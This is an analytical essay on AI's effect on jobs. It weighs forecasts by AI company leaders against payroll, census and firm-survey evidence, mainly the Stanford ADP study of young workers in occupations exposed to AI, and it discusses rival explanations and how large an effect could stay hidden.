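Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, superforecasters and the public most of all. This is true of capabilities and revenue, but the same people were right about employment, so it would be a mistake to correct their job forecasts by the amount they missed on mathematics. Someone who foresaw the 94% on FrontierMath and assumed that jobs would change to match would have forecast employment less accurately than the superforecasters did.

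### Predictions by AI company leaders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most widely quoted job forecast. In May 2025, he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment was then a little over 4%, so even a rise to 10% would put about ten million more people out of work.

Neither half of the prediction had come true by May 2026, the early end of that range, but the range runs to May 2030. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so even a clear miss in 2030 would not show how wrong the forecast had been.

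We can check two other predictions at least in part:

- In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Companies did start to use agents. The effect on output is hard to find, and over 80% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years.
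- In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The deadline runs from February to August 2027. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October 2026, so meeting it would take a very rapid improvement.

Todd finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about AI progress, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Stretching Amodei's range in the same way would make it run from May 2026 to May 2040, which is too wide to plan around. Todd's finding also comes largely from predictions about what models can do. Unemployment depends as well on what millions of employers do, and AI company leaders have no special knowledge of that.

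They also have an interest in being believed, because investors who expect a product to replace half of junior office staff will expect an enormous market for it. Amodei may be sincere, but his forecast needs support from someone who does not sell the product.

### How reliability, adoption and demand widen the range

A simple calculation shows how far apart reasonable forecasts can be. Take an office occupation in which AI could do half of the work. The share of labour saved, s, is that half multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed and by the share of employees whose firms use AI for this work. If labour makes up half of costs and firms pass on all their savings, then:

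jobs afterwards / jobs before = (1 − s) × (1 − s/2)^(−e)

Here e is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In the middle case, success and adoption are both 50% and e is 1, so s is 12.5% and the number of jobs falls by 7%. Each row of the table changes only the inputs it lists.

| Input | Low value | High value | Change in jobs, low to high |
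|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 35% | 80% | −5% to −11% |
| Adoption | 32% | 78% | −4% to −11% |
| Demand (e) | 0.5 | 2.5 | −10% to +3% |
| All three together | | | Anywhere from −25% to +5% |

The low value for reliability is OpenAI's success rate on tasks that take four to eight hours, and the high value is METR's stricter standard. The adoption values are the employment-weighted estimates from the Census Bureau and from US executives. The values for demand are illustrative because demand differs so much between products.

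Reliability and adoption determine the size of the effect, but demand can determine whether the occupation grows or shrinks. The 25% loss occurs when AI works well, most firms use it and customers buy only a little more at the lower price. If customers bought much more, the same technology and adoption would produce a 5% gain.

Timing adds to the uncertainty. If the odds of adoption keep growing 1.6-fold a year, adoption would take a little over four years to rise from 32% to 78%. In that time, the time horizon could double 14 times at METR's latest pace, or seven times at the original one. The calculation also ignores the time people spend checking AI's work, which would reduce the savings, and any new occupations that AI creates.

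## What employment data show so far

Companies hire and lay off people for many reasons, so the change in total employment since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 does not measure AI's effect. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI, usually by comparing workers or firms that AI should affect strongly with others it should affect less.

### How researchers look for an effect

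The standard method is called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in the more affected group − change in the less affected group

Some studies compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI, and others compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Both designs assume that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the trends were parallel before AI arrived.

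Firm-wide shocks can distort the comparison. Suppose a hospital has 100 young billing clerks, whose work is highly exposed to AI, and 100 young nursing assistants, whose work is not. The hospital loses a contract and cuts both groups by 10, and then AI replaces another 10 clerks. If researchers compared the remaining 80 clerks with assistants at a thriving hospital, they would wrongly attribute the job losses from the contract to AI as well. Researchers therefore often add a separate term for each firm in each month, so that they compare jobs only within the same firm. Here they would compare 80 clerks with 90 assistants and find a relative decline of 11%. These terms cannot remove the effect of a shock that affects only clerks, such as a simpler billing system.

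### The Stanford payroll study

The most influential study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The economists sorted occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by exposure to AI and followed employment in each group by age.

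| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed quintiles | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed quintiles | +10% |
| All workers aged 22–25 | −2% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed quintiles | about +10% |
| All ages, most exposed quintile | +4% |
| All ages and occupations | +6% |

The headline figure of 19% comes from the first two rows. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell to 89% of its starting level, while employment of their less exposed peers rose to 110%. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, exposed employment is 19% lower than if it had kept pace. About half of this gap is growth that did not happen, so the figure does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

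The same data show no widespread displacement, and the two findings are compatible because the affected group is small. The two most exposed quintiles accounted for 57% of jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds in 2022. If those jobs had grown by 10%, the age group would have more jobs than it does now, by about 12% of its 2022 total. But the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2% of all jobs, even if AI caused all of it and none of the missing workers found other work. Total employment in the sample grew by five times that amount.

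In a simple comparison that does not adjust for firm-wide shocks, the gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Successive versions of the study reported 13%, 16% and 19%, which makes the gap look as if it is widening faster than it is, because only the 19% comes from the simple comparison. The first two figures, including the 16% that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in November 2025, came from regressions that held firm-wide shocks constant.

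Most of the change came from reduced hiring. Young workers now leave the most exposed occupations at a lower rate than before, whereas layoffs should have raised that rate. The drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. Base pay hardly diverged, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The economists also separated occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude in them. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of use that automates tasks. Use that complements workers had no significant effect on employment in this age group, but employment of workers aged 41 to 49 rose by 2.4% per standard deviation. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since a general slump would not obviously affect occupations differently according to how people use Claude in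 them.

### Does the gap appear in other data?

ADP's customers are larger than average, and its sample over-represents exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell 13 points behind the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in the survey, with a 95% interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The results are similar in professional services, information and finance, at −23 and −21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the exposed group fell behind by 7 points in the ADP sample but pulled ahead by 25 in the survey. Changes to the survey's population weights explain part of this difference. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, but something similar seems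 to have happened in office-based industries.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern in government records from employers. It compared industries within states rather than occupations. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Their employment stayed stable in less exposed industries. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is calculated by dividing hires by employment, which had shrunk.

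Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately after the launch, which weakens the case that AI caused the drop. Only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI in production, so few had probably automated much junior work within months of the launch. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation of automation, but a different cause already present in late 2022 would also produce an immediate drop.

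### Testing the rival explanations

Iscenko and Millet (2026), two Google economists, argue that the Stanford reading is flawed and that rising interest rates are another possible cause. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Google sells AI and has an interest in their conclusion, but the objection is still worth testing.

The table shows how the Stanford estimate changes when the researchers hold other features of occupations constant. The estimate compares employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

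| Held constant | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Share of jobs offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates may have contributed to the gap, but they don't fully explain it. Accounting for them makes almost no difference, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. This test relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries, so it may miss effects on office work. In a separate analysis, Tucker allows that interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025.

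Employers also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of the later decline could be a correction. In the Stanford data, exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. A correction should have stopped there, but the exposed group lost about 17 more points by June 2026.

That argument is stronger evidence against the overhiring explanation than for AI as the cause. The exposed group lost its first 13 points in a little under two and a half years, a rate of over 5 points a year. It lost the next 17 in about three and a half years, or just under 5 a year, so the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT appeared. A cause that began in 2020 and continued, such as remote work or disrupted education, would fit this pattern at least as well as AI.

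Tax changes are a weaker explanation. From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they incurred it, which made programmers more expensive. But excluding computer occupations leaves the estimate almost unchanged, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. The gap also kept widening after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

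Offshoring cannot fully explain the divergence. It should mostly affect jobs that people can do from anywhere, but the divergence also appears among bank tellers and receptionists, whose jobs are hard to do remotely. Payroll records do not show whom a company hires abroad, so they cannot rule out offshoring as an explanation for programmers. Whether remote work explains the divergence is also disputed. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data and found that the link remained.

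Education is the most serious problem, because controlling for it halves the estimate. If young graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the right one. But language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that degrees teach, so education could also be how AI affects these jobs. In that case, controlling for it removes part of the real effect. The gap also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, which suggests that graduates' troubles are not the only cause.

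Young people also suffer whenever employers hire less, because they have no job to keep. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that focuses on workers, argues in its *Class of 2026* series that AI is probably not driving the weak job market for young people, since unemployment has also risen for those without degrees. A general slowdown can explain why all young people are struggling, but not why those in jobs exposed to AI are doing so much worse. France's statistics office, Insee (2026), reports that employment in the most exposed activities, notably programming, has turned down over the past two years in both France and the United States while output has grown. This suggests that falling demand is not the only reason for weak hiring in programming. In both countries, the adjustment seems to fall mostly on young entrants.

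After these tests, AI remains a plausible cause of part of the gap, but nobody knows how much. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford team's summary, also acknowledges that its within-firm estimates, which were the basis for the earlier headlines, have become more sensitive to technical choices.

### Evidence from other countries

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, compared hiring in France across occupations by their exposure to generative AI, meaning how easily it could do or assist their tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others. Le Monde Informatique's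 *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

French firms that report using AI intensively do not differ significantly from other firms in total employment. Fewer people are leaving their jobs, which helps explain how hiring can fall without a visible drop in headcount. Suppose a company of 100 people normally hires 15 and loses 15 each year. If it now hires 12 and loses 12, it still has 100 employees but hires three fewer people. An Irish government report described by Gizmodo similarly concluded that AI has affected hiring and entry more than existing workers.

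Evidence of an AI effect is weaker in Canada. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring (reported in MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (reported in Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). That pattern fits a general slowdown, though AI could still have worsened the decline in some occupations. The Bank of Canada also sees few signs of a large effect, but some hints that certain people are finding it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations (Banque du Canada, *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA*).

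Danish registers allow researchers to link what workers say about AI to their actual hours and earnings. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. Using differences in employers' chatbot policies, they found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their time, so a small result is unsurprising. The main estimates cover people who already had jobs, however, so they do not contradict a fall in hiring of beginners. The surveys also ended before firms made much use of agents, so the results provide little evidence about late 2026.

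The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks whether the mix of US occupations is changing unusually fast. It uses a dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |share of occupation i now − share of occupation i at the start|

The dissimilarity index, D, is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore an earlier occupational mix. If programmers fall from 2% to 1% of workers and carpenters rise from 1% to 2%, D is one percentage point. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's launch than in the early years of the internet, and that the faster change had begun before the launch. This is good evidence against a rapid upheaval by 2025. However, the index would barely change if junior jobs became scarce, because it counts older and younger workers in the same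 occupation as one group.

### What happens at firms that adopt AI

Surveys of firms can establish whether a particular employer uses AI, which exposure scores cannot. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2% of firms in the Census Bureau's late-2025 supplement had AI-related cuts in employment. Firms that used AI in more business functions or invested more in it were more likely to report cuts. Once the researchers accounted for both factors, wider use by individual workers made no significant difference. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries and got similar answers, with more than 90% seeing no effect on employment over three years.

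These answers suggest that large direct job losses are unlikely, but their accuracy depends on managers knowing what caused a change. A manager who leaves three junior posts unfilled may not think of this as a cut.

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links Ramp's payment records to employment histories from online career profiles, so it does not rely on managers. The sample covers 21,559 US firms and runs to February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Within each sector, the paper compares adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI but would later do so at a similar intensity.

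| Adopters | Firms | Average staff | Monthly AI spending per employee | Change in headcount over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third by AI spending per employee | 1,664 | 27 | $34 | +10% (entry-level +12%) |
| Other two thirds | 3,969 | 193 | $3 | −0.6%, not significant |

Ramp's result is evidence that adopting AI doesn't usually make a company shrink right away, but it is much weaker evidence that AI creates jobs. A typical firm in the first row spent around $900 a month on AI, and after 18 months it had about 32% more staff than the comparison firms. Such a small amount of spending is unlikely to have caused so much growth. More plausibly, young companies that have just raised money buy AI tools and hire at about the same time.

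Comparing early adopters with later ones reduces, but does not remove, the problem of stronger firms adopting first. In 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption, headcount at heavy adopters already differed significantly from that of the comparison firms. The gain is significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media. Adopters may also grow by taking customers from competitors, in which case their new jobs partly replace jobs lost elsewhere.

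The heavy adopters employed about 44,000 people, compared with roughly 770,000 at the lighter adopters. For the lighter adopters, the estimate is close to zero, with a 95% interval from about −4% to +3%. That interval does not rule out a job loss larger than the one executives expect.

*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) uses records covering nearly all US employers to compare industries and states with different exposure to AI. Employment rose by 4% for each additional standard deviation of exposure where AI probably needs human collaboration, but did not change significantly where AI can work alone. The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it may reflect older AI tools or other advantages of these industries.

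### How large an effect could stay hidden

About a third of US employees work at firms that use AI. Suppose those firms now employ 2% fewer people than they would have without it, and nobody else is affected:

1. Total employment is lower by 2% of a third, or about 0.67%.
2. With about 160 million US payroll jobs, that is a little over one million jobs.
3. Spread over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026, it is about 25,000 jobs a month.

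The margin of error on the official monthly change in US payroll jobs is more than 100,000. Adding up many months reduces sampling error, but we still don't know how many jobs there would have been without AI. Revisions to the official figures can also be large. In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced a preliminary downward revision of 911,000 jobs for a single year. An AI effect of one million jobs over three and a half years could therefore easily go unnoticed in the national total. If economists could reliably detect only departures of at least 1% from the expected path of employment, adopting firms would have to cut about 3% of their jobs before the effect was detectable.

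A change of one million jobs would be obvious if it were confined to 22- to 25-year-olds in a few occupations, so payroll records with ages and job titles can show a pattern that national employment figures do not. But looking at many small groups makes it easier to find differences that have nothing to do with AI.

Freelancers are not on the payroll, so none of the employment studies above would count their lost work. Kharazian and colleagues describe earlier work by Stevens, which found that firms that relied heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT later spent less on them and more on AI. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, these firms spent about three cents more on AI.

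*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a review by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption is still modest. A finding of no visible effect therefore does not rule out a loss of a million American jobs.

### What the record says about the forecasts

The data so far are least consistent with forecasts that treat exposure to AI as job loss. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4% in the ADP data, only slightly less than average. For half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear, as Amodei warned could happen, employment would have to fall much faster than it has so far. The closest available measure, employment of young workers in exposed jobs, had fallen 11% from its 2022 level by June, or about 3% a year. To reach half of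 its 2022 level by May 2030, the end of the period he gave, it would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on.

Forecasts that AI would not affect any group of workers also look doubtful, though the evidence against them is weaker because the cause of the youth gap is uncertain. *AI 2027* predicted turmoil in the market for junior programmers by late 2026, and the American and French data give that prediction some support.

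The small forecasts are harder to test than the dramatic ones. Executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years, nearly the same as the hidden loss in the example above. National data could not distinguish that outcome from Acemoglu's modest estimates or from no effect. Suleyman's deadline for automating most white-collar tasks has not passed. The ADP sample ends in June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so employment data cannot yet show how employers will respond to models of that generation.
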